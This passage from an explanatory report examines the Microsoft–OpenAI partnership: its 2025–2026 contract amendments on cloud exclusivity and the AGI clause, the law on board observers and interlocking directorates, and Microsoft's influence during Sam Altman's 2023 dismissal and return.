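- It could develop products with other companies. Those sold through an API had to stay on Azure, but other products could run on any cloud.
- It could sell API access to US national security agencies on any cloud.
- It could release some models with open weights, which anyone can download.
- It kept its consumer hardware outside Microsoft's licence, a few months after agreeing to buy a device company co-founded by the designer Jony Ive.

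Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on computing, so OpenAI could now negotiate with other suppliers without offering each deal to Microsoft first. OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, which gave Microsoft a known amount of business.

Both companies could reasonably call this an improvement, since Microsoft had a more secure licence and OpenAI had a structure in which it could raise far more money. On the licence alone, though, Microsoft gained more. It had previously risked losing access to OpenAI's best technology just when that technology became most valuable, and now its access ran until a fixed date.

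### OpenAI's products on Amazon's cloud

The rule that API products must stay on Azure soon caused trouble. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion. According to Foley, OpenAI planned to buy 2 gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, and Amazon's cloud business was to become the only outside cloud distributor of OpenAI's Frontier platform.

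The agents that Frontier manages carry out long tasks and have to keep track of what they have done. An ordinary API request is *stateless*, meaning that the service handles it separately and keeps no information between requests, as a *stateful* service does. Amazon's customers were to get a "Stateful Runtime Environment", which, according to SiliconANGLE, helps developers manage the data that agents use. A stateful product still uses a model to generate its answers, however, so the companies could disagree about whether it counted as an API product.

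In a joint statement on the day of the announcement, Microsoft and OpenAI said that Azure remained the exclusive cloud for stateless APIs. They said any stateless calls to OpenAI's models that resulted from its work with Amazon would run on Azure, as would OpenAI's own products, including Frontier. Amazon could therefore distribute a service that ran partly on Microsoft's computers.

The statement also said that the revenue share had always covered OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers. Microsoft would therefore make some money when OpenAI sold through Amazon, but this only partly made up for the loss of exclusivity. A customer who bought OpenAI's models through Amazon might also buy storage, databases and security there, and Microsoft would get no share of that spending.

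Foley reports that Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the Amazon deal but took no legal action. The joint statement shows no conflict and describes partnerships like Amazon's as something the contract had always allowed. Outsiders therefore have documents showing what the companies agreed to allow, but must rely on press accounts for how strongly they disagreed about it.

The distinction was difficult to maintain. OpenAI's customers increasingly wanted agents, but its contract with Microsoft classified products by a technical feature that was less clear in agents. Microsoft could have tried to enforce its exclusivity in court, but it would have been suing its largest AI customer over a product that OpenAI needed to sell to pay its Azure bills. Two months later, the companies dropped the distinction.

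### The April 2026 amendment

On 27 April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that OpenAI could serve all its products on any cloud. According to SiliconANGLE, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said OpenAI's models would be available to customers of Bedrock, Amazon's model catalogue, within weeks. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, so OpenAI may now license its technology to Amazon or anyone else.

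Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and OpenAI's products will launch first on Azure, "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". This is stronger on timing than a parity clause, which would require only a simultaneous release, but the announcement contains no equivalent promise on prices or features. Read literally, the exception would let OpenAI launch a product elsewhere first only if Microsoft were both unable and unwilling to support it. Foley takes it to mean unable or unwilling, which makes more commercial sense.

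Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its own revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total that neither company has announced. Under the October terms, a finding of AGI would have ended these payments. Microsoft can now count on them for longer, but the cap limits how much it will earn if OpenAI grows very quickly.

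OpenAI gave up the option of ending the payments through AGI, which had become harder to use, and Microsoft gave up an exclusivity that OpenAI was already working around. Analysts at Directions on Microsoft, the research firm where Foley works, saw the amendment differently. Wes Miller thought it partly acknowledged that neither company was clearly in the lead any more. David Berry stressed that Microsoft could now choose the best models from several developers, while OpenAI would have to be the best to attract cloud firms.

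OpenAI probably gained more than Microsoft from the change to the licence. It can now reach companies that buy their computing from Amazon or Google, which leaves it better placed if it falls out with Microsoft. Microsoft would be hardly worse off in that case than before the change, because it can still use the same models until the same date, but it can no longer keep them from its competitors.

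Willison (2026) traced the AGI clause through the companies' own statements. In February, the companies confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged. The April announcement, two months later, contains no reference to AGI or the panel.

| Microsoft's right | If OpenAI reached AGI before October 2025 | If the panel verified AGI under the October 2025 terms | After April 2026 |
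|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Did not cover AGI technology | Continued through 2032 | Runs through 2032 |
| Exclusivity | Did not cover AGI technology | Ended | Already gone |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Did not cover AGI technology | Ended | Continues through 2030, up to a cap |
| Access to research methods | Did not cover AGI technology | Ended | Unconfirmed |

Foley concludes that the clause is gone, and TechYes treats the panel as gone too. The announcement supports both sources on the licence, exclusivity and payments, which now either run to a fixed date or no longer exist. A finding of AGI would therefore have no announced effect on them.

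Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods are less certain. April's announcement lists a licence for "models and products", the same words October's used for the rights that excluded research. Because the companies described the new deal as an amendment, terms they didn't change may still apply. In that case, the panel would remain only to decide whether Microsoft loses access to the methods before the end of 2030. The companies may equally have removed both the panel and the research terms to simplify the contract, which was one of their stated aims. It is also unconfirmed whether the computing limits on Microsoft's own AGI work still apply.

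The accounting note on OpenAI in Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2026 doesn't settle the matter. It mentions the October 2025 agreement, the investment and the revenue, but not the panel or research rights. OpenAI's filing might contain the answer. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported in June that OpenAI had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US securities regulator. Anthropic had to attach important contracts to its public filing, and OpenAI would probably have to do the same.

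The April terms appear to be the latest. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026), dated 28 July, reported that the companies had revised their partnership "again". It is not evidence of another amendment, because the terms it lists are the ones the companies announced in April: a non-exclusive licence through 2032, capped payments through 2030 and the freedom to use any cloud.

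### How much the two companies depend on each other

Microsoft's reported stake in OpenAI has shrunk since the restructuring, from roughly 27% in October 2025 to about 25% in June 2026, as OpenAI issued shares to new investors. Microsoft has not announced a sale. By June 2026 it had paid $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it had promised. It recorded a net gain of $6.5 billion on OpenAI for the year, mainly from the restructuring, after a net loss of $4.8 billion the year before. These figures are changes in the investment's accounting value, so they show little about how much cash the partnership produces.

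Revenue is a better measure. Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, or about $6 billion a quarter. In the next quarter it earned $10 billion, more than it made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences and Surface devices, according to Bishop. Microsoft doesn't separate Azure sales from revenue-share payments in the annual figure. The revenue share is capped and ends after 2030, but Azure sales could continue for as long as OpenAI needs the computing.

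OpenAI accounts for an even larger part of Microsoft's future business. Foley reports that Microsoft's backlog of cloud orders reached $625 billion in the last quarter of 2025, and that OpenAI accounted for 45% of it, or about $281 billion. On its April 2026 earnings call, Microsoft reported that contracted future revenue had grown 99% in a year, or 26% excluding OpenAI.

*"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) takes its figure from an analysis of Microsoft's filings. The figure is an estimate, because Microsoft does not publish this percentage. If it counts only OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, it misses part of the dependence. In April 2026, companies were paying for more than 20 million work subscriptions to Copilot, which uses OpenAI's models alongside others. Microsoft would still receive the subscription fees if OpenAI took its computing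 elsewhere, but it needs good models to keep those customers.

The licence gives Microsoft some protection by keeping its existing products running, so the company can replace some of OpenAI's work gradually. Microsoft told investors in April that it was "innovating on OpenAI IP" to improve its products and lower their cost. Its two examples, both from Copilot, were a feature that searches a company's documents in several steps and a research assistant that adjusts how much it reasons to the difficulty of a request. Microsoft was also introducing its own models for transcribing speech and generating images, and offered Anthropic's models to customers.

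OpenAI has reduced its dependence on Microsoft by buying computing from more suppliers and selling through more clouds, but it cannot leave quickly. It still has to buy the Azure services it committed to in October 2025, and to share revenue with Microsoft through 2030 even when customers buy elsewhere. At the end of June 2026 it owed Microsoft $6 billion, about as much as Microsoft had earned from it in an average quarter of that year.

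## What a board observer can do without a vote

From November 2023 to July 2024, Microsoft also had an observer seat on OpenAI's board, which let one of its employees attend meetings but not vote. Such seats are common in private companies. *The Board Observer* (Gasaway and Winter, 2025) cites a January 2024 survey by the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), a US trade body, in which 82% of venture capital funds reported using board observers.

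The investor that leads a funding round may get to choose a director, while the others often have to settle for an observer or quarterly updates. Founders who don't want to give up control also prefer observers to directors. Business Law Today's *Considerations in Drafting Board Observer Arrangements* (2014) describes an observer seat as a possible compromise, in which the investor gets more information and the company gets some assurance that the investor won't unduly influence its decisions.

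### What the contract provides

A director's rights come from company law, but an observer has only the rights in a contract between the company and the investor. Gasaway and Winter explain that the usual contract lets the observer attend all meetings of the board and its committees and receive everything the company gives the directors.

The contract also needs to require notice of meetings, because a right to attend is useless to someone who hears about the meeting afterwards. Even with notice, an observer can miss important decisions. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, directors can act without meeting if they all agree in writing, and they can discuss a decision among themselves beforehand.

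Observers can normally ask questions and give their opinions. *The Impact Observer* (Packin and Alon-Beck, 2026) cites a 2025 Delaware case about the 3D-printing company Desktop Metal, where observers appointed by a shareholder had spoken during the board's discussions of a merger.

Most contracts exclude observers from some discussions, most often those involving legal advice. Attorney–client privilege usually lets a company keep its lawyers' advice secret, even in court. The privilege covers directors but not observers, and in most circumstances the company would lose it by letting an observer hear the advice. Contracts also frequently let the company withhold trade secrets and other sensitive information from observers, particularly if the investor competes with the company.

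For an AI lab and a partner firm, this second exclusion could cover many of the board's most important discussions. OpenAI's board had to consider new models, other suppliers of computing and its negotiations with Microsoft, and Microsoft had an interest in all three. A broad exclusion would have kept Microsoft's observer out of these discussions, while a narrow one could have let Microsoft learn how much OpenAI was prepared to concede. The terms of the seat are not public, so outsiders can't tell how broad the exclusion was.

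Directors must keep the board's business confidential as part of their duty of loyalty to the company, but observers must do so only if they or their employer have agreed to. The National Venture Capital Association's model contract used to require observers to treat information in a "fiduciary manner", but the association removed those words in 2020. Many companies now rely on their standard non-disclosure agreement.

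Confidentiality is difficult because an observer attends on the investor's behalf. Banning all reporting back would defeat the purpose of the seat, so the contract has to specify who at the investor may receive the information and what they may do with it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Board Observers Improve Corporate Governance?*, which Packin and Alon-Beck wrote while Microsoft still had its seat at OpenAI, raises this problem. Microsoft's observer could report what happened at OpenAI's meetings to Microsoft, which had just hired leading staff from Inflection, one of OpenAI's competitors.

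The contract should also settle when the seat ends, since shareholders can't vote an observer out. Tibet Pharmaceuticals, which sold shares to the public around the start of 2011, agreed to have two observers until either the investors who bought those shares owned less than 5% of the company or the share price stayed at $24 or more for 15 trading days in a row.

### How an observer differs from a director

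The table follows Gasaway and Winter's account of Delaware law.

| | Director | Board observer |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | Yes | No |
| Access to information | Generally unrestricted | Only what the contract allows |
| Legal advice to the company | Shares the privilege | Usually has to leave the room |
| Duties to the company | Care and loyalty | None from the role itself |
| Confidentiality | Part of the duty of loyalty | Depends on the contract |
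| Removal | By shareholders' vote | Depends on the contract |
| Protection if sued | From statute and the company's own rules | Has to negotiate it or rely on the investor's insurance |

Directors owe the company *fiduciary duties* of care and loyalty, which require them to act carefully and put the company's interests ahead of their own. Directors who breach these duties can be sued in the company's name. An observer doesn't face that risk, but could still be liable for negligence for misusing confidential information. An observer also lacks some of a director's defences. For example, Delaware courts generally defer to a director's honest and careful business decisions, but not to an observer's actions.

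In a case involving Tibet Pharmaceuticals' two board observers, a US appeals court considered how similar observers are to directors. The company had not told buyers of its shares that its main business had defaulted on a loan. When the news came out, the share price collapsed and investors sued. US securities law makes directors liable for errors in a *registration statement*, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. The same liability applies to people whom the document names as "performing similar functions".

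The company's document had warned that the observers might "significantly influence the outcome of matters submitted to the Board". The trial judge thought an observer arguably had more influence than a director, who could cast only one vote, and wanted a jury to decide. The appeals court disagreed. Judge Hardiman (2019), writing for the majority in *Obasi Investment Ltd v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, found that the observers differed from directors because they couldn't vote, their loyalty was to the bank that had chosen them, and shareholders couldn't remove them. He argued that a respected financial analyst might also sway a board, but nobody would call the analyst a director.

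Judge Cowen dissented because Congress had written "similar", not "identical". The majority looked only at how the registration statement described the observers, not at what they did in the boardroom. Its ruling is therefore good authority on an observer's formal powers but weak evidence of how much influence observers have in practice.

### Less power or less accountability

The lack of fiduciary duties can be read as a sign of how little power observers have. Directors owe duties to the company because they run it. Observers have no authority to run it, so such duties would have nothing to govern. Hardiman's reasoning tends to support this reading, and Business Law Today describes fiduciary duties for observers as largely inconsistent with the principles behind those duties.

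In *Board Observers*, Packin and Alon-Beck call the role "control without formal control", because the investor keeps much of a director's influence without having to answer for how it uses it. A Microsoft executive serving as a director of OpenAI would have had to put OpenAI's interests first when the two companies disagreed. As an observer, the same executive could argue for whatever suited Microsoft, and OpenAI couldn't sue for disloyalty.

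An observer's influence depends partly on how the board makes decisions. If the directors are divided and settle the matter by vote, an observer can do little once the discussion is over. If they try to reach a consensus, as many start-up boards do, a persuasive observer may have as much influence as a director.

An observer's influence also depends on whom the observer represents. OpenAI's directors had good reason to listen to Microsoft, which supplied their computing, and would probably have taken its doubts more seriously than those of a small fund. This influence came from OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft rather than from the seat, and Microsoft could have raised the same doubts in a phone call. The seat gave Microsoft the chance to hear about a decision early enough to object.

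The law limits how much influence an outsider can have over a board without taking on a director's duties. Under UK law, a person whose instructions the directors usually follow is a *shadow director*, and Delaware imposes fiduciary duties on a shareholder that actually controls the board. Advice that the directors sometimes take falls well short of both tests, so a partner firm could have a good deal of influence through an observer without meeting either.

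Packin and Alon-Beck also see an advantage in observers' lack of duties, because an observer who isn't worried about liability may question a plan that every director accepts. Their 2026 article proposes special observers who would warn a board when it strayed from the company's public mission. Many of the professionals they surveyed liked the idea, but the surveys were small and the respondents had chosen to take part. At labs with public missions, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, a partner firm's observer would be a poor choice for this job, because it could conflict with protecting the partner's investment.

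### Microsoft's seat at OpenAI

Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board when the directors dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. Microsoft then pushed for one, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board*. Altman soon returned, most of the directors left, and the new board gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat. Deannah Templeton, a longtime Microsoft employee, held the seat until July 2024, according to the *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the two companies.

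Packin and Alon-Beck interpret Microsoft's choice of an observer seat as an attempt to learn about OpenAI's governance without the antitrust risk of a full directorship. If so, the attempt worked for only a few months, because on 9 July 2024 Microsoft notified OpenAI in writing that it was giving up the seat immediately.

In the letter, which Axios quotes, Microsoft said it had accepted the role while OpenAI was rebuilding its board, and that the position had given it insight into the board's activities "without compromising its independence". Microsoft said it had since seen "significant progress" by the new board, was confident in OpenAI's direction and no longer considered its "limited role as an observer" necessary.

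The press gave antitrust scrutiny as another explanation for Microsoft's resignation as an OpenAI board observer. The FTC and the UK's CMA were examining the partnership, and EU regulators had announced in June that they would re-examine it. Alex Haffner, a competition lawyer quoted in *Microsoft resigns from OpenAI board as antitrust scrutiny intensifies* (Chan, 2024), thought it was "not hard to conclude" that this scrutiny had heavily influenced the decision. According to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2024), Reuters reported that Microsoft wanted to ease US and UK regulators' concerns, but that a source at one agency doubted the move would be enough.

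In June 2024, Apple announced that its Siri assistant would be able to pass users' questions to ChatGPT. Bloomberg reported in early July that OpenAI intended to give Phil Schiller, an Apple executive, an observer seat on its board. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that Apple would not take the seat.

Microsoft may have stopped observing the board both because OpenAI was better run, as it said, and because of antitrust concerns. But progress at OpenAI doesn't easily explain why Apple dropped a seat it hadn't yet taken. Antitrust caution would explain both decisions, but a simpler possibility is that OpenAI didn't want two rival technology firms listening to the same board meetings. Without internal documents, the antitrust explanation is likely but unproven.

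OpenAI then stopped having board observers. Instead, it promised to meet regularly with its business partners, including Apple and Microsoft, and with some of its investors, among them the venture capital firms Khosla Ventures and Thrive Capital. Fortune (2024) considered this a far more sensible approach. OpenAI could now decide what to tell its partners and when, whereas an observer hears the directors argue and sees the board papers.

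Microsoft could still learn about OpenAI without its observer seat. The FTC staff noted that it would continue to receive some information from OpenAI, and the licence gave it technical knowledge that an observer might never hear at a board meeting. Other investors also had access to confidential information without a seat. Altman stated in a sworn declaration that some investors in OpenAI's October 2024 funding round would lose this access if they made a non-passive investment in a competitor.

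After Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board, it still secured its stake in the restructured company and a longer licence through contracts and negotiation. This suggests that the seat was one of its less important ties to OpenAI.

### The ban on sharing directors with a competitor

Regulators were interested in the seat partly because Section 8 of the US Clayton Act bars *interlocking directorates*, in which the same person or firm serves as a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time. A plaintiff doesn't have to show that the companies fixed prices or exchanged secrets, because the law is meant to remove the opportunity to do so. According to Cadwalader's *FTC & DOJ* (2025), the remedy is limited to ending the overlap.

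The law exempts companies that compete only slightly. At the start of 2025, it did not apply if either company's competing sales were below $4.86 million or below 2% of its total sales, or if each company's competing sales were below 4% of its total. The percentage limits allow very large firms a lot of competing sales. A company with annual sales of $250 billion, roughly Microsoft's size in 2024, could have nearly $5 billion of sales in competition with a lab and still qualify for the 2% exception.

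Microsoft and OpenAI had shared a full director before Templeton. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman joined Microsoft's board in 2017 and served on OpenAI's from March 2018 to March 2023, according to the court's order. The FTC staff, who did not name him in their text, put the overlap at "over three years". They cited a CNBC report that he left OpenAI's board to avoid potential conflicts of interest.

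Hoffman was a director of both companies, so the difficult question was whether they competed. They hardly did in 2018, when OpenAI was mainly a research organisation. By early 2023, OpenAI was selling ChatGPT subscriptions while Microsoft was putting OpenAI's models into its own products. Section 8 allows a year's grace when a change in circumstances makes a lawful pair of directorships unlawful, which might have covered Hoffman's last months on both boards. For Templeton, the question was whether section 8 applied to an observer at all.

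### The agencies' argument about observers

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competing lab, xAI, added both people to his lawsuit. On 10 January 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission filed a *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* in the case. The agencies took no position on what Microsoft or OpenAI had done, but wanted to influence how the judge interpreted the law.

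The agencies started from court rulings that a company can break section 8 by placing its agent on a competitor's board as a director. One court had also warned that a company couldn't escape the law by giving its agents on the board another title. The agencies concluded that an observer "may be" a director "in certain circumstances", and gave the example of a company that uses an observer to get into a meeting that section 8 would otherwise bar it from.

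Cadwalader took this to mean that observers should face the same prohibitions as directors. The agencies' wording is narrower, because "in certain circumstances" implies that some observers fall outside the rule. Their example does little to show which ones. Section 8 forbids serving as a director, not attending a meeting, so the agencies assumed part of what they needed to prove when they used that example.

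The main argument against applying section 8 of the Clayton Act to board observers is that Congress wrote "director or officer", and an observer is neither. The law firm Cadwalader also describes the section's text as relatively narrow. In 2020, two FTC commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, objected to an observer seat connected with the tobacco company Altria's investment in the e-cigarette maker Juul. They wrote that observers have no vote, but "they certainly have a say". They based their objection on section 5 of the FTC Act, a broader ban on unfair methods of competition that can cover conduct violating only the spirit of section 8. They would have had less need for section 5 if section 8 clearly covered observers.

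*Obasi* also supports the argument that Section 8 doesn't apply to board observers. The securities law in that case covered people "performing similar functions" to a director, and the court still excluded observers. Section 8 doesn't contain those words, so its text is even less favourable to the agencies.

The comparison is limited, however, because the law before Hardiman concerned the accuracy of a document. He distinguished it from another securities rule, meant to stop insiders from profiting from what they know, and accepted that under that rule a person's access to inside information could matter more than their title. Section 8 is partly meant to prevent competitors from exchanging sensitive information, which an observer can pass on as easily as a director can. The agencies therefore have a better argument from Section 8's purpose than from its wording.

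The statement had support from both parties, including the FTC's two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (2025), Ferguson wrote that he would have left out the section 5 argument because the case couldn't affect how the FTC enforced that law. He became the agency's chairman later that month.

### A ruling on timing

At a hearing in February 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers expressed "significant concerns" about Hoffman and Templeton, the two people connected to Microsoft, according to Fortune (2025). A month later, she dismissed the section 8 claim without deciding whether an observer could count as a director. Both had left OpenAI's board before Musk added the claim in November 2024, Templeton by four months.

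The agencies had already argued that leaving a board doesn't automatically end a case, because the company might do the same thing again or still have sensitive information from the meetings. In a 1981 case, an appeals court allowed the FTC to proceed even though the director had resigned.

Gonzalez Rogers held that later Supreme Court decisions required a different approach. A company that gives up a seat after someone sues must show that it won't repeat the conduct. If the seat ended before the claim, the person suing must first show a present injury or an imminent threat of one. Musk offered articles and interviews in which Hoffman seemed unhappy about leaving, but the judge did not think these showed he was likely to return. She did not discuss the agencies' point about information Microsoft might have kept.

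The ruling makes it hard for a competitor to challenge a seat that no longer exists. A partner firm can therefore use an observer for several months, end the arrangement when regulators become interested, and probably avoid a private lawsuit under section 8. The firm keeps whatever it learned in that time, and a court can't easily undo that.

### Observer seats since the ruling

Lawyers continued to treat the statement as a warning. Bloomberg Government's *Clayton Act Scrutiny’s Rise Calls for Board Interlock Review* (2025), published eight months after the ruling, described the statement as a sign of stricter enforcement. Cadwalader advised companies to ask prospective directors about both directorships and observer seats at competitors.

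Regulators have also acted against observer rights outside the AI industry. In December 2024, after scrutiny by the Justice Department, the Chinese technology firm Tencent removed two directors from the board of Epic Games, a video game company, and gave up its unilateral right to appoint directors or observers there. The US committee that reviews foreign investment for national security risks can examine even a small foreign stake in a company with critical technology if the investor gets an observer seat.

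In 2024, OpenAI decided to have no board observers from any of its partners or investors. Google has no board rights at Anthropic. It is unconfirmed whether any partner firm holds an observer seat at another lab.

A company and its investors have less reason to create an observer seat once the company is listed on a stock market. Gasaway and Winter call observers "exceedingly rare" at listed companies, which have to publish regular reports and whose investors have other ways to apply pressure. A seat can also make shares harder to sell, because an investor can't lawfully trade while its observer has important information that the public lacks. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, as Lichtenberg reported, so having an observer at Anthropic could make it harder for Amazon or Google to sell its large stake.

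## Microsoft's role when OpenAI dismissed its chief executive in 2023

Microsoft had neither a vote nor an observer on OpenAI's board when the directors dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. Five days later he was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him had lost their seats. Microsoft had worked to keep Altman and his team together, so the episode is a good test of how much power a partner firm can have without a board seat. Much of the evidence became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which went to trial in 2026.

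### What the directors could decide

The directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI chose the chief executive, and no investor could vote them out. The six directors were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit in January 2026, described a 2019 OpenAI memo that gave investors approval rights over "Major Decisions". These included changes to the company's structure and any merger or dissolution. Investors' votes depended on how much they had invested, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of the money, so it could block such a decision by itself. GeekWire's examples don't include choosing a chief executive, and the directors didn't consult Microsoft before they dismissed Altman.

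The directors had authority over OpenAI but often knew little about what it was doing. Toner and McCauley learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from social media. Altman said the board had discussed a chat product for months, but accepted that he probably hadn't emailed the directors about this release. In January 2023, he asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, when OpenAI should start charging for ChatGPT, and Nadella replied that sooner was best. The answer may have changed nothing, since Altman was already aiming for the end of the month, but it shows that Microsoft could give its opinion on an important product decision without a board seat.

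### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI also had a joint Deployment Safety Board, separate from OpenAI's board of directors. Microsoft (2023) said in its response for the UK's AI Safety Summit that the companies set up this review process in 2021. If a model reached certain levels of capability, the safety board would review it before its first release. Microsoft gave GPT-4 as an example of a model reviewed this way.

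By Toner's account, however, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a New Yorker investigation from April 2026, which dates the test to 2022. Microsoft ran the test through its Bing search engine, and users didn't know they were trying a new model. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test.

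Microsoft at first disputed this account. In June 2024, a spokesman told the New York Times that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4. The company later acknowledged that small tests of Bing had included results from an early version of the model, and that the safety board had approved them only afterwards. Semafor noted in February 2023 that Microsoft had been slow to disclose the tests.

The episode shows a weakness in the joint safety board. Microsoft's licence let it run OpenAI's models on its own computers, so the board's review worked only if Microsoft submitted a model and waited for an answer. OpenAI could have complained or gone to court, but Microsoft was its only supplier of computing and its largest investor.

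### The five days in November

On the evening of Thursday 16 November, the directors told Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, that they were about to dismiss Altman and wanted her to replace him temporarily. On Friday she warned Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman. OpenAI's announcement said that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The directors had also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company that day, followed by several researchers.

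On Saturday morning, Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". That evening he passed on a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, saying that Microsoft had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could register it on Monday morning. Smith wrote that Microsoft could then fund it and "support Sam in whatever way is needed".

By Sunday evening the directors still hadn't reinstated Altman. They replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Nadella then announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues.

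On Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss him, signed it too. Nadella gave interviews the same day. Jones (2023), in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*, reported that Nadella said "surprises are bad" and wanted changes to how OpenAI was run, but left open whether Microsoft would ask for directors of its own.

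Altman and the remaining directors reached an agreement on Tuesday night. He returned as chief executive but not as a director. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board. In a statement published by Microsoft (2023), Altman said he had decided on Sunday to join Microsoft, and was now returning to OpenAI with the new board and Nadella's support.

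### What gave Microsoft its influence

Microsoft's job offer to OpenAI's employees probably mattered most. Nadella confirmed in sworn pretrial testimony that Microsoft had estimated the cost of taking in OpenAI's team at roughly $25 billion. That would have been enough to match employees' pay and the shares they had not yet fully earned, so they could have left together without giving up most of their money.

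Without the offer, many employees might still have resigned, but they would have had to find jobs at different companies or raise money for a start-up. The directors could have waited to see how many really left. Nadella said in his deposition that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that the worst outcome would have been for everyone to go to Microsoft's competitors.

Microsoft's job offer was more attractive because the company was OpenAI's only supplier of computing. A threat to cut OpenAI off would have been extremely serious, but GeekWire reported no such threat in the documents it examined. Carrying one out would also have harmed Microsoft, because its own products depended on OpenAI's models.

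However, OpenAI's researchers couldn't continue their work without a very large number of chips. According to GeekWire's report on the trial, Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, and had diverted scarce computing from its own AI teams. If Microsoft had been only a wealthy investor, it could have matched the employees' pay but not offered them these machines, so its offer would have been much less useful to them. Google, however, could have made an offer similar to Microsoft's.

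Microsoft's licence would have survived OpenAI's collapse, so Microsoft had time to look for a solution. In a podcast interview, Nadella said of OpenAI, "we are below them, above them and around them". When Musk's lawyer asked about this remark at trial, Nadella answered that he had been talking about the technology, and that Microsoft's rights in it would not simply disappear if OpenAI failed. He added, "We have agency," according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

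The licence might also have let the employees continue from OpenAI's existing models instead of starting again, though Microsoft's contract restricted its use of OpenAI's research to build AGI. Altman could probably have returned even if Microsoft had held no licence. Microsoft would then have depended even more on OpenAI's survival, and would have had at least as much reason to help him.

Nadella's public statements probably had less effect by themselves, because he could have told the directors in private that he wanted changes, and they would have known how important Microsoft was. The job offer, however, had to be announced publicly so that hundreds of employees could learn of it and use it in their letter.

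### Microsoft's opinion of the new directors

Microsoft's executives also tried to influence who would join the board. On Tuesday 21 November, Altman discussed candidates with Nadella, Scott and Smith by text. The candidates' names remained secret until May 2026, when a version of the messages with most of the redactions removed came out at the trial.

GeekWire reported that Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a board candidate who had run Google's cloud business. Scott suggested Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, but Nadella pointed out Gordon's ties to Amazon. Nadella testified that he objected to both candidates because of their connections to Microsoft's competitors. His reason was Microsoft's commercial interest rather than the nonprofit's mission. Neither candidate joined the board.

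Microsoft didn't get everything it wanted. Smith called Summers "so mercurial" and thought he was too risky, but Altman said he would accept him, and Summers became a director. One of Nadella's suggestions, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, joined the board in March 2024.

Musk's lawyers treated the messages as evidence of Microsoft's influence over the nonprofit. According to California Insider, one of them, Marc Toberoff, told reporters after Nadella's testimony that Nadella had a conflict of interest because he was approving a charity's directors while he had a duty to maximise Microsoft's profit. Nadella testified that the board could have ignored his suggestions and that Altman had started the discussion.

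Nadella was right about the formal position, and the choice of Summers shows that Microsoft had no absolute veto. But Altman was negotiating the new board with the old one, and he asked Microsoft's executives whether they could "live with" the result, so their objections could affect whom he proposed even though the directors owed Microsoft nothing. A week later, *OpenAI's ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company's rivals* (Meyer, 2023) relayed reports that Microsoft and other investors would get no seats on the enlarged board. Microsoft received only an observer seat, which it later gave up.

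### The employees and the share sale

Another explanation is that OpenAI's employees forced the directors to give in, and Microsoft merely gave the employees somewhere to go. Scott wrote in an email that weekend that a "whole horde" of them had contacted Altman and Brockman to express loyalty and say they would resign. Some researchers had already left on Friday, two days before Nadella announced the job offer.

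Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of their shares that, according to press reports, valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The crisis put that sale at risk. Employees could protect it by restoring Altman and keeping the company intact. If they moved to Microsoft instead, they would have to rely on its promise to compensate them.

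The share sale helps explain why employees wanted the directors to back down, but not why the directors believed that nearly everyone would leave. Employees who resigned without another offer could have lost a great deal of money. Microsoft's offer greatly reduced that risk and made their threat to leave credible.

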